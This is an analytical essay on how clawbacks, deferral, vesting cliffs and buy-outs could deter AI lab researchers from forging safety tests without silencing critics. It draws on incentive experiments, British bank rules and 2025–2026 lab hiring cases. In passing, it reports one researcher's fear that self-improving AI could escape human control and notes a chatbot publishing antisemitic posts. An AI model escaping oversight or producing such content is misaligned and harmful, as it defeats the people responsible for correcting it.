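Nobody has published an experiment on whether AI researchers would accept clawbacks or pay penalties tied to safety conduct. Economists have tested the simpler question of whether people turn down a job because its pay includes a penalty. One job might pay $100 plus a $100 bonus for meeting a target, and another $200 minus a $100 penalty for missing it. Both pay $200 for success and $100 for failure. But people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, so the second job should be harder to fill.

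*Bonus and Penalty Incentives Contract Choice by Employees* (Luft, 1994) reports controlled experiments in which employees were more likely to accept a contract that offered a bonus than an apparently identical one that threatened a penalty. When they had to judge their past performance from memory, their preference for the bonus grew with experience.

de Quidt (2014), in *Your Loss Is My Gain*, cautioned that Luft's samples were small and then found the opposite in a much larger experiment. He recruited 1,450 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for short tasks. They typed out 50 distorted strings of characters for a flat fee and learned how accurate they had been. A few days later, he offered them more of the same work, with part of the pay described as either a bonus or a penalty.

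People who saw the penalty version were 25% more likely to accept, and their typing was about 6% more accurate. The two versions attracted people of similar ability. In a follow-up survey, workers thought the penalty contracts were more generous, possibly because they noticed the higher base pay. The published paper, de Quidt (2018), covers six experiments. None showed that people disliked penalties, and in four of them the penalty version attracted more workers. The effect disappeared in two experiments that changed what stood out in the offer.

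Later work makes penalties look less attractive. *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts* reports an experiment in which most workers preferred the bonus contract, and the penalty contract detectably raised productivity only among the roughly 20% who preferred it. *Do Effort Differences between Bonus and Penalty Contracts Persist in Labor Markets?* (Gonzalez, Hoffman and Moser, 2020) found that the extra effort under penalties vanished when people could choose their contract. A review by IZA World of Labor concludes that describing pay as a loss doesn't seem to stop people from signing a contract or change who signs. However, people see penalties as more unfair and controlling, and some evidence suggests that they cheat more under them.

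These experiments changed how the pay was described but not the amounts. A lab that adds a penalty to its existing grants makes them worse for employees, however well it words the clause. The stakes were also much smaller. In de Quidt's experiment, the pay that depended on accuracy was only $1.50 or $3, while a researcher with $5 million at stake can hire a lawyer and compare offers with friends. De Quidt thought firms were most likely to gain from penalties when hiring for short, routine jobs with little screening.

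A typist could also predict her own score and didn't need to trust anyone's judgment of her conduct. The researcher's 3% worry is mostly about whether her managers will judge her fairly, which none of these experiments tested.

De Quidt found that raising base pay from $0.50 to $2 increased acceptances by 36% but also brought in less able workers. A lab that offset a penalty with higher pay might also attract weaker applicants, though its interviews should screen out most of them.

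In the experiment most like a clawback, Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025) randomly chose which of 294 car dealerships received sales bonuses in advance and had to return them if they missed their targets (*The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*). The estimates were imprecise but strongly suggested that paying in advance did substantial harm. The study didn't measure hiring, but its results give reason for caution to any lab that plans to pay researchers an advance and take it back after a bad audit.

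### What executives and bankers asked for

If executives want extra pay for accepting a clawback, their pay should have risen when the SEC's 2022 rule imposed one on listed companies that had never had one. The study that found these companies hiring more accountants found no rise in their chief executives' pay, Leeds School of Business reports. Some companies even tied more of that pay to performance measures the clawback covered, according to Richter (2025), in *Research suggests SEC rule to curb CEO pay improves financial reporting*.

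Studies of companies that voluntarily adopted clawbacks have reached different results on executive pay. *Valuation Consequences of Clawback Provisions* found no evidence that chief executives' pay rose afterwards. A student thesis by Aanen found that executives' total pay did rise, mainly through pay that didn't depend on performance, which these clawbacks can't recover. That rise is consistent with a compensating differential, meaning extra pay for accepting the risk of a clawback, but the thesis deserves less weight than the published research.

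According to the American Accounting Association, a study of large American companies from 2007 to 2013 found that finance chiefs' bonuses became 98% more sensitive to accounting results after companies adopted clawbacks. Boards may have been more willing to reward good results once they could recover bonuses paid on false ones. A lab that could cancel stock over forged tests might likewise feel safer paying generous bonuses for good testing.

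The results for chief executives are encouraging for supporters of narrow penalties, but they don't show that a penalty would cost a lab little in extra pay. Companies have rarely used their clawbacks. An executive who sees a 0.1% yearly chance of losing $3 million should want only about $3,000 a year in extra pay to accept that risk, and no study could detect that amount in a pay package worth millions. The SEC's rule also applied to every company on the main American exchanges, so an executive couldn't avoid it by moving from one of those companies to another.

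British banks had much harsher terms, and their regulators eventually judged them too burdensome. In October 2025 the regulators cut the longest wait for a senior banker's full bonus from eight years to four. The old maximum was seven years of deferral plus up to a year in which the banker couldn't sell the shares. Senior bankers can also now receive part of a deferred bonus after one year instead of three.

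The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) gives competition as one reason for shortening pay deferral periods. The regulators expected the change to help British firms attract and retain staff, since most other countries with such rules had shorter periods. They first proposed five years for senior managers, then reduced it to four after hearing from the industry. They also stopped expecting banks to notify them before paying someone extra to stay, because three respondents said the requirement had made it harder to keep staff.

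The new rules let banks defer less of each bonus. Banks used to defer £600,000 of a £1 million bonus. Now a bank has to defer only 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest, which comes to £468,000.

Another reason was that banks had moved more of their staff's pay into fixed salaries. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) explains that this matters because a bank can cut a bonus quickly when someone is at fault. A lab that deferred stock for eight years could face the same problem, because researchers might ask for more salary instead, and salary is the hardest pay to take back.

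The regulators chose four years partly because 70% of bad outcomes in recent years had come to light within that time, and fewer than half within three. The other 30% emerged later, when the bonus might already have been paid. The regulators thought they could manage this by freezing awards during investigations and letting banks cut other bonuses an employee hadn't yet received.

This is better evidence of what regulators and banks believed than of how many bankers had left. Only twenty organisations responded, and banks have an interest in looser rules. Still, the regulators had run a strict scheme for almost a decade and had good reason to defend it. A lab could copy their method by measuring how long its own safety failures take to surface and deferring pay for only about that long.

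### Labs that dropped the cliff

AI labs have recently limited their own ability to take back equity from new staff. OpenAI cut its vesting cliff from the usual twelve months to six in April 2025, and in December it told employees that it would drop the cliff, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI had shortened its own cliff in the summer of 2025.

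A vesting cliff lets a lab impose a large penalty for almost any reason. The researcher in the first example earns $1 million of stock a year. If her lab fires her the day before her first anniversary, a one-year cliff costs her all of it. With monthly vesting and no cliff, she would lose at most one month's worth, or about $83,000.

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told staff that dropping the vesting cliff should encourage new employees to take risks without worrying that the company would dismiss them before they received any equity. She probably had ambitious projects in mind, but her reasoning also applies to a new hire who thinks a safety test is inadequate and has to decide whether to tell her manager. Without the cliff, the new hire would lose less equity if she were dismissed for speaking up, but so would a colleague dismissed for carelessness.

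xAI provides the only direct evidence of how such a term affects hiring at a lab. People involved in its recruiting said candidates accepted offers more often after the change, according to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI scraps six-month equity cliff for new hires*. They gave no figures, and xAI had other problems that year. Its Grok chatbot had published antisemitic posts, and some candidates disliked Ani, its animated companion. Acceptances might have recovered anyway as the bad publicity faded.

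OpenAI and xAI also had a strong reason to be generous because rivals were trying to hire the same people. The changes suggest that the labs thought candidates cared about losing stock early on. They don't show how much extra pay a safety penalty would require, since a narrow penalty threatens only employees who break a particular rule, rather than every new employee as a vesting cliff does.

### Who would turn the job down

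A penalty could change who works at a lab as well as what the lab pays, because some employees have much more to fear from it than others. In a hypothetical example, three employees each hold $5 million of unvested stock at a lab considering two clauses. Under the first, an employee loses stock for knowingly signing off a test that never ran, and an outside panel decides each case. The second lets managers cancel stock for "unsafe conduct". The invented percentages show each person's yearly chance of losing all their unvested stock, followed by the average cost.

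| Employee | Forged tests, judged by a panel | "Unsafe conduct", judged by managers |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, rarely criticises the lab | 0.1%, or $5,000 | 0.5%, or $25,000 |
| Careful, often criticises the lab | 0.1%, or $5,000 | 6%, or $300,000 |
| Careless, popular with managers | 4%, or $200,000 | 0.8%, or $40,000 |

If the lab offers everyone $50,000 a year to make up for the clause, the clause on forged tests repels only the careless employee. The clause on unsafe conduct repels only the careful critic, who may be the person the lab most needs. (This ignores risk aversion, which would raise all the costs.)

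The figures are based on the assumption that people know fairly well how careful they are. A careless engineer may think he is careful and accept the narrow clause, leaving the lab to rely on catching him later. An honest engineer might also avoid any lab that threatens its staff, because she sees the threat as a sign of how managers will treat her.

The experiments don't support this idea. De Quidt found that penalties and bonuses attracted people of the same ability, but he tested typing accuracy, not honesty or willingness to criticise an employer.

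Researchers' moves between labs give some indirect support to the idea that safety commitments attract careful people. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then took a nearly identical job at Anthropic. Lazzaro (2024) argued in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that a lab's safety record might be becoming an advantage in hiring.

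In early 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified settings. Soon afterwards Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research, left for Anthropic and praised its "talent, research taste and values", Mint reports. He also wanted to return to hands-on research, so the contract may not have been his main reason. Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw robotics hardware, said she was quitting because of the contract.

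Anthropic has also lost people over its values. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left in February 2026, partly to explore a poetry degree and partly because of a change to the company's safety policy. If a lab attracts people by promising to be careful, weakening that promise gives them a reason to leave.

Dario Amodei says Anthropic's values help it keep staff. When Meta was offering some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, Anthropic refused to change how it paid people. He said Anthropic lost two employees to Meta, while OpenAI lost several dozen. But he was describing his own company at a bank's investor conference, and many employees would have stayed because of Anthropic's rapidly rising share price, whatever they thought of its values.

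None of these moves involved a penalty on pay. Leike and Kalinowski objected to what their employer was doing, and fining engineers who forge tests would not have addressed either objection. A penalty on executives who waive required tests might appeal more to people like them, because it would make it more expensive for executives to break a lab's promises. The moves are also a biased sample, because people who leave over a lab's values may say so in public, while researchers who leave because they find its safety rules tiresome will probably give another reason.

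There is also little evidence that discretionary penalties repel critics. After OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, Jasmine Wang wrote that colleagues who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why", according to The Indian Express. A candidate who believed her would see more risk in joining OpenAI than one who believed the company's denial. Nobody has published figures on whether candidates have turned OpenAI down since.

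The evidence weakly supports the pattern in the table. Executives have accepted narrow clawbacks without an obvious rise in pay, while two labs gave up a broad power over new employees' stock when they wanted to hire more easily. The more worrying prediction, that a vague clause would drive away critics in particular, is based mostly on reasoning and a few people's accounts.

### Leaving before the stock vests

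Jacob Coxon gave up unvested stock when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months there, because he feared that AI systems able to improve themselves could escape human control. The 27-year-old British researcher worked on training new models and had moved from OpenAI earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report based on a Wall Street Journal interview.

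He left Anthropic before his stock began to vest at six months, so he kept none of it. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios' *Scoop*. He still owns stock in OpenAI, which made it easier for him to leave but also gives him a financial interest in one of Anthropic's main rivals.

Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety. He thought its efforts were sincere, but he didn't think any company could develop such powerful AI responsibly without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown. Neither a better nor a harsher pay clause would have kept him.

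His resignation shows that unvested stock doesn't keep everyone from leaving, but not how many people stay because of it. A colleague who shared his fears but waited two more months for her stock wouldn't have made the news. Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably received their stock, so people may well wait to protest until they can afford to.

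### Staying without keeping quiet

A discretionary penalty could silence critics without making many of them leave. If the careful critic in the table already works at the lab, she loses all $5 million of her unvested stock by quitting. Criticising the lab costs her $300,000 a year on average, most of which she can avoid by keeping quiet. Unless she feels very strongly, she'll probably stay and say less. A critic who hasn't joined yet can avoid the clause by working elsewhere.

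The lab could therefore have excellent retention figures and still have a serious problem. Because few people had left since the clause was introduced, its managers might conclude that staff didn't mind it. OpenAI's old exit agreement showed the difference between keeping staff and keeping them quiet even more clearly, because it tried to silence people after they had left.

To be safe, a lab needs people who stay and keep criticising it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that when Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger is senior and would be hard to replace, so his example doesn't show that a junior engineer would feel equally free to criticise the company.

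Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that critics inside labs have more influence than they might expect, because companies fear that staff will come to see them as "the bad guys" and that hiring will become harder. Unvested stock weakens this influence, since a threat to quit is less believable from someone who would lose $5 million by leaving. If managers could also cancel the stock of employees who objected, they would have even less to fear from those employees.

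A lab could check whether employees delay raising safety concerns for fear of losing unvested stock by comparing how often they raise them before and after a large vesting date. If 1,000 employees had a large vesting date in June, and 10 of them raised a concern in May and 30 in July, the difference would be very unlikely to be chance. Fear of losing the stock would be one plausible explanation. An outside body should do the counting, because employees who waited out of fear won't want their managers to know.

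## How the market for AI researchers shapes the outcome

Cancelling a researcher's unvested stock punishes her only if nobody else replaces it. Companies hiring senior people often pay for the equity they give up by leaving, an arrangement known as a buy-out. Suppose a researcher forges a safety test and, before her lab finds out, leaves for a rival that replaces her $3 million of unvested stock. The old lab has nothing left to cancel, so she escapes the penalty.

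The chance of a buy-out therefore belongs in the deterrence condition. Leaving out the discount for delay, the penalty deters her when

p × L × (1 − m) > G

Here m is the chance that a rival buys her out before her lab would have caught her. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of losing $3 million, an expected loss of $600,000, outweighed a $400,000 bonus. If m is 50%, her expected loss falls to $300,000, and she skips the test. The penalty no longer deters her once m exceeds one third.

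Penalties deter much more when the lab checks a researcher's work quickly. If one researcher in five takes a buy-out from a rival each year, nearly half will have gone after three years, but fewer than 2% after a month. A lab therefore loses almost no deterrence to its rivals if it audits its tests within a month, but about half if it waits for flaws to surface years later.

A rival lab can also undo a penalty by giving a new $3 million stock grant to a researcher whose old lab has just cancelled hers. The rival may not know why she lost the stock, or may know and want to hire her anyway.

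Banning buy-outs would be a crude solution because it would also stop new employers from compensating a researcher who gives up $3 million to leave a lab she thinks is reckless.

### The British rule on buy-outs

British bank regulators ran into this problem after they introduced malus. A banker who expected trouble could change jobs and have her new employer buy out, or replace, the bonus her old one cancelled when she left. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Buy-outs of variable remuneration* (2016) discussed four responses: banning buy-outs, making banks keep a leaver's deferred bonus alive, applying malus to the replacement bonus, or relying on existing clawback rules. Clawbacks would have missed most of the money, because they applied only to pay that had vested before the banker left.

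The Authority chose to apply malus to the replacement. Suppose a banker with £600,000 of deferred bonuses moves from Bank A to Bank B. She asks Bank A for a statement of what she is giving up and how long it would have remained at risk. Bank B can replace up to £600,000 and must tell Bank A if it does. Her new contract must let Bank B reduce the replacement award if Bank A finds that she did something wrong.

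Two years later, Bank A discovers that she hid the risk of a trade. Under the January 2016 proposal, it must give her its reasons, consider her reply and treat her as it would current staff. It then sends Bank B a "reduction notice" for, say, £400,000. Bank B has to cancel that amount, less anything it has already cancelled, and claim back from her any of the money it has already paid out.

Bank A can do this only for misbehaviour, a material error or a serious failure of risk management, not for poor profits alone, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's final policy. The rule applies to contracts signed from 1 January 2017 and, as the law firm HSF Kramer (2016) notes, covers British branches of banks based outside Europe. It doesn't apply if a banker takes a job in New York, or at a London firm that the Authority doesn't supervise.

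No reduction notice seems to have become public. The Prudential Regulation Authority expected banks to report such cases to it every year, but other bankers can't learn from confidential reports how likely they are to lose money. The Authority's rulebook still defined the notice in September 2026, so the rule remains in place. Some regulators are moving away from mandatory penalties, though. That month Britain's Financial Conduct Authority proposed making malus and clawback optional for firms such as wealth managers, the law firm DWF reports.

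Bank A has little financial reason to use the rule. Its award to her disappeared when she resigned, so Bank B keeps the £400,000. Bank A pays for the investigation and may have to defend it in court. It might still use the rule to satisfy its regulator, to show current staff that leaving won't protect them, or to punish someone for joining a competitor. The Authority worried about the last motive, particularly at large banks, which was one reason it required former employers to act fairly.

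If AI labs adopted a version of this rule, an outside panel should make the finding of misconduct instead of the former employer, and the new lab should have to carry it out. If OpenAI had been able to send such a notice to the next employer of the three safety researchers it fired, those researchers could have lost stock at a lab that had no complaint about them.

A single lab could also let leavers keep their deferred pay, an option that British banks disliked. Suppose a lab holds back $1 million of a researcher's bonus from last year for two years, and promises to pay it on time even if she resigns, as long as nobody finds that she forged a test. A rival that hires her has no forfeited pay to replace, so the money remains at risk after she moves. She can also quit in protest without giving it up. The banks objected that this would cost more and give people less reason to stay. A lab should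 weigh the second objection carefully, but a penalty that still applies after a researcher resigns is very useful in a market where people move every year or two.

### People who leave before the evidence arrives

*Excess Risk Taking and Competition for Managerial Talent* (Acharya, Pagano and Volpin, 2014) models why competition for talent might reward the wrong people. In the model, some managers can earn high returns safely, while others can earn them only by taking large risks. Employers can't tell them apart at first. If managers stay with one employer, it eventually learns which type each one is, can assign them suitable work, and can use some of the profit from the best managers to supplement the pay of the rest.

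Competition breaks this arrangement because once a manager has proved her talent, rivals bid her pay up to everything she is worth, and her employer has no surplus left for its other managers. A manager who is unsure of her ability then has a lot to lose from finding out, so she takes risks, collects good results for a year or two, and moves before the risks become apparent. Each company provides an "escape route" for its rivals' staff. Anything that makes moving harder, such as a slow job search, reduces the damage.

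The model predicts that a researcher at an AI lab who gets fast results by cutting corners will look as good as a careful one, and will leave before anyone can tell the difference. Even if she isn't dishonest, she may prefer to be gone by the time people learn how good her tests were.

In the model, the company winds up a manager's project when she leaves, so nobody ever learns whether it was sound. A lab, by contrast, keeps using the AI system that a departed researcher tested, and it keeps the logs. It can still discover a forged test three years later, but it may have no pay left to cancel. Letting the finding count against her at her next job should therefore help more at a lab than in the model.

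### Results that are easy to measure

Competition can also make staff neglect safety without leaving or breaking any rule. *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) studies employers who compete for talented people by offering steeper performance pay. Suppose one lab pays every researcher $1 million, and a rival pays $600,000 plus $200,000 for each new capability a researcher adds to a model. A researcher at the first lab who expects to add four capabilities would earn $1.4 million at the rival, while one who expects to add only one would earn $800,000 there and so stays. The first lab loses its best researchers until it copies the bonus.

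Bonuses can be tied to new capabilities, which can be counted, but not to how carefully someone checks a colleague's test. As bonuses grow, people shift their effort away from work that is hard to write into a contract, such as managing risk and helping colleagues. A penalty for forging tests wouldn't stop this, because someone who checks a test carelessly hasn't forged anything.

In the 2013 version of the paper, Bénabou and Tirole find that society does best with a moderate amount of competition for workers. To hold pay down, a company with little competition offers weak incentives, which is also wasteful. Limits on bonuses can help when competition is fierce, but they may create other distortions.

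The model fits labs only loosely. Most of a researcher's pay is stock, which rises with the company's value rather than with her own results. But managers also decide who gets promotions and new stock grants, and they very likely favour people whose work shipped.

### When compulsory deferral works

Regulators might respond to all this by forcing labs to defer pay. Whether that would work depends partly on what other jobs researchers could get, according to Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*. Their model is about banks, whose shareholders want too much risk because taxpayers bear some of the losses. An employee's care lowers the chance that the bank fails, and she gets a bonus if the bank survives for long enough. Her incentive to take more care is

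V × I(t)

V is what the bonus is worth to her on the day she signs, and I(t) measures how much a little extra care raises her chance of collecting it after t years. I(t) grows with time, because a long clean record is better evidence than a short one.

Suppose a researcher could earn $2 million elsewhere, so her bonus has to be worth about that much, and thorough work raises her chance of collecting it by 5 percentage points for every year she waits. Thorough work is then worth $200,000 to her if the bonus comes after two years, and $300,000 if it comes after three. Since rival employers have already set the size of the bonus, her employer gets more care from her by delaying it longer.

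A law that requires employers to defer pay for three years burdens those who planned to pay after two years and accept less care. They must bear the cost of the longer wait anyway, so they may as well demand the extra care that comes with it. In the model, a moderate rule therefore reliably increases care when employees have good outside options.

When they don't, the employer can get more care by waiting longer to pay the bonus or by making it bigger. A deferral rule makes big bonuses more expensive, so the employer might choose a smaller one and accept less care. The result depends on how quickly the evidence arrives.

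Very long deferral always backfires in the model. If an employee's discount rate is ten percentage points above her employer's, a bonus she values at $1 million costs the employer about $1.35 million after three years, $2.7 million after ten and $7.4 million after twenty. Waiting produces better evidence, which lets the employer shrink the bonus, but the cost of waiting eventually grows faster than the evidence improves. Careful work requires the biggest bonuses, so the employer cuts it first. The employer can make up the rest of her pay with salary, which the rule doesn't cover.

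A compulsory clawback on bonuses adds nothing here, because an employer that has to wait before paying a bonus will already choose to cancel it after a failure. Extending the clawback to salaries would help when employees have good job options elsewhere, but California's wage law would be an obstacle for labs in that state.

The employee in this model compares jobs only once, before she signs, and nobody buys her out in year two. A rival's offer before she signs helps make deferral work, but an offer a year later can make the penalty worthless if the rival replaces the pay she would forfeit. Fierce bidding for researchers is therefore not necessarily good for deferral, and compulsory deferral for AI labs would also need a rule on buy-outs.

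Based on their model, Hoffmann and colleagues also think that before regulating pay, regulators should make bank shareholders put more of their own money at risk, because shareholders who fear losses will design better contracts themselves. For an AI lab, the nearest equivalent is probably liability backed by compulsory insurance.

### Bidding for researchers in 2025 and 2026

Competition is strong for people who build AI models, but not for everyone else at a lab. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) reported in December 2025 that pay for AI and machine-learning engineers had risen by more than 30% in a year. Walker, who works at Carta, a company whose software tracks who owns shares in private companies, also reported that the average package for someone joining a startup, counted in shares, was half as large in 2025 as in 2022. The two figures cover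 different periods and measure different things, so they give only a rough idea of the gap.

The same penalty could deter a security guard but have little effect on a star researcher. If a guard loses $200,000 of stock for helping someone copy model weights, no rival lab will replace it. A researcher who loses the same amount has a much better chance of getting a rival to replace it, and she can also do far more harm.

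Some of the most sought-after people also change jobs quickly. In 2024 Google spent about $2.7 billion on a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the technology behind modern chatbots. The deal reportedly earned him between $750 million and $1 billion. NDTV's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* (2026) reports that he left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years later. Nobody accuses Shazeer of misconduct, but a departure that quick would be awkward for any clawback scheme that relies on evidence that is slow to emerge.

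Barret Zoph's case is more relevant, because his employer did complain about his conduct. Zoph co-founded Thinking Machines, a startup run by Mira Murati, and was its chief technology officer, a post Murati had held at OpenAI. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Messy Human Drama That Dealt a Blow*, he contacted Altman in October 2025 about returning to OpenAI. By January 2026, Zoph and two colleagues were talking to OpenAI and Meta about moving together. That month Murati fired him, and within hours all three had signed offers from OpenAI.

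Murati told her staff there were problems with Zoph's performance, trust and conduct. A source told Wired that he had passed confidential information to competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings back three top researchers from Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines*. Zoph told The Wall Street Journal that Thinking Machines fired him only after learning he was leaving. He said it had never cited poor performance or unethical conduct as a reason, and called any suggestion otherwise "false and defamatory". Fidji Simo said OpenAI didn't share Murati's concerns.

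Outsiders can't tell who is right, whether Zoph lost any stock, or whether OpenAI replaced it. If the allegation was true, it didn't stop a leading lab from hiring him. If it was false, a British-style rule would have given Thinking Machines a way to cut his pay at a competitor based on an accusation made as he left.

Barret Zoph left OpenAI in June and became a vice president of research at Google, according to *Barret Zoph, cofundador de Thinking Machines, se une a Google*, an August report from the Argentine outlet Cadena 3. Because he changed employers twice in about eight months, any finding about his time at Thinking Machines would have had to reach both OpenAI and Google.

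These are famous people, and most researchers probably stay longer. But a penalty matters most for people with a lot of influence over models, who are also the people rivals most want to hire.

### When staff can sell

How easily staff can sell their shares also affects how much a lab can recover, because a clawback is easier to enforce while they still hold them.

In April 2026 Anthropic completed a tender offer in which current and former staff and other selected shareholders sold nearly 180 million shares, according to IBTimes UK. The price was $25.91 a share, or about $4.66 billion in total. The same shares would have been worth about $14.9 billion at November's listing price. The sellers missed that gain, but no lab can freeze the money they received.

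A listing lets many more people sell their shares, but usually in stages. Under Anthropic's lock-up, whose terms vary between holders, eligible staff could sell up to 10% of their covered shares on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company publishes its results for 2026. Someone with $10 million of covered shares could have sold $1 million on the first day and could sell another $3.5 million after the results, leaving $5.5 million locked up.

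A lock-up stops a researcher from selling her shares but doesn't let the lab take them back. If her stock agreement also had a clawback, the lock-up would give the lab time to use it. For example, the lab could finish auditing last year's tests before she can sell each batch of shares.

The difficulty of a buy-out also depends on how easily the recruit can sell the rival's shares. Google can offer shares that she can sell as soon as they vest. OpenAI can't yet, because Altman has delayed its listing until 2027, as NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports. If a researcher discounts shares by 20% because she can't easily sell them, OpenAI has to offer $3.75 million of stock to replace $3 million of Anthropic's. That makes a buy-out somewhat harder, but a company that already pays its staff so much in stock could still do it.

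Employees may also wait to criticise their lab until they can afford to, so a lab that restricted their equity sales to strengthen its penalties would probably hear less criticism.

### Four kinds of market

The same trade-off appears under other market conditions, because a job market that protects someone who forged a test usually protects an honest critic too. The table below compares these conditions using invented numbers. Each researcher has $3 million of unvested stock. One is considering forging a test for $400,000, with a 20% chance that the lab would find out. The other often criticises the lab, and each year there is a 6% chance that managers will cancel her stock under a vague penalty for "unsafe conduct".

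Either researcher has a 60% chance that a rival will replace the stock she loses when many rivals are bidding, and a 10% chance when few are. Under a shared industry rule, penalties follow people between labs, but 10% still escape to employers outside the rule. If demand for researchers falls, nobody replaces the stock, and anyone who loses it also loses her job and $2 million of future pay.

| Market | Expected loss from forging a test | Expected loss from criticising the lab |
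|---|---|---|
| Many rivals | $240,000 | $72,000 |
| Few rivals | $540,000 | $162,000 |
| Shared rule, managers punish "unsafe conduct" | $540,000 | $162,000 |
| Shared rule, panel punishes only forged tests | $540,000 | about $3,000 |
| Falling demand | $1 million | $300,000 |

When many labs compete for researchers, the penalty doesn't deter the forger, because she expects to lose less than the $400,000 she gains. The vague clause mostly drives the critic away rather than silencing her, because she can take a better offer. Her old lab loses someone who might have spotted its mistakes, though her new lab gains her. Of the four cases, this one is closest to the market of 2025 and 2026, at least for top researchers.

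When a lab has few rivals, the penalty deters forgery. It also keeps critics quiet, because they would risk $162,000 a year by speaking up and have few other places to work. If only three companies can afford to train the best models, this could happen even while those companies are growing quickly.

A shared rule can deter forgery without silencing critics only if it is narrow and someone independent applies it. The $3,000 in the table is the expected loss from a 0.1% chance that the panel wrongly finds against her. A vague shared rule would be as bad for critics as a market with few rivals, and arguably worse, since every lab would have the same power over them. Even a narrow rule may lead some people to avoid the covered labs and join a small startup, a university or a lab in another country. A forger would have the strongest reason to do so.

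Labs would have the most power over researchers if demand for researchers fell. If AI systems do more of the research, a lab may stop hiring, and a dismissed engineer may struggle to find a comparable job. The penalty would then drive away almost nobody and deter most deliberate breaches, but it would also silence many critics. That silence would be more dangerous because fewer people would be left to notice a bad test.

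The penalty could be weaker than the table suggests for two reasons. First, a lab that no longer competes for staff would make smaller stock grants, so it would have less stock left to cancel as older grants vested. Second, demand for researchers may fall unevenly. If a lab replaces 900 of its 1,000 researchers with AI systems, rivals might bid more than ever for the remaining 100.

### Why labs can't simply agree

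Labs have not agreed on a shared rule, though competition for researchers gives them a reason to want one. Quartz compares the bidding for AI staff to a prisoner's dilemma, in which labs would all save money if they capped pay together, but a lab that capped pay alone would be at a disadvantage. Long deferral or harsh penalties could create the same problem, since the first lab to impose them would lose recruits to the others.

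American competition law makes such an agreement risky because companies that hire the same people count as competitors for those workers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat price fixing, which includes fixing pay, as illegal whatever the reason. An agreement not to buy out one another's staff would also be risky. In 2010 the Justice Department made Google, Apple and four other technology companies end agreements not to cold-call each other's employees. Four of the companies later agreed to pay $415 million to settle a lawsuit by their staff.

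Labs that agree on pay terms to make AI safer may still violate antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had stopped its members from competing on price, and argued that cheap work would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence. Labs would be making a very similar argument if they defended an agreement on pay terms by saying that competition makes AI unsafe.

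An agreement among labs to penalise only forged tests is harder to judge, because it wouldn't set how much anyone earns. The labs could call it a safety standard, but it would still fix one of the terms on which they pay people. A cautious lawyer would probably tell them not to sign it unless the government offered some protection.

Legislators could provide that protection by requiring the clause, or by ordering labs to honour an outside panel's findings about people they hire. British banks follow the buy-out rule because their regulator imposed it, so they never had to agree among themselves. A standards body could also define what counts as a forged test and leave each lab to decide how it affects pay.

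A lab can adopt and publish a narrow clause without waiting for any of this, and rivals can independently decide to copy it. On the invented figures used earlier, a careful researcher with $5 million of stock would want about $5,000 a year to accept a penalty for forged tests, before any allowance for risk aversion, or $2.5 million a year for 500 such researchers. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore a poor excuse for not penalising forged tests, though it is a good one for not deferring everyone's stock for eight years.
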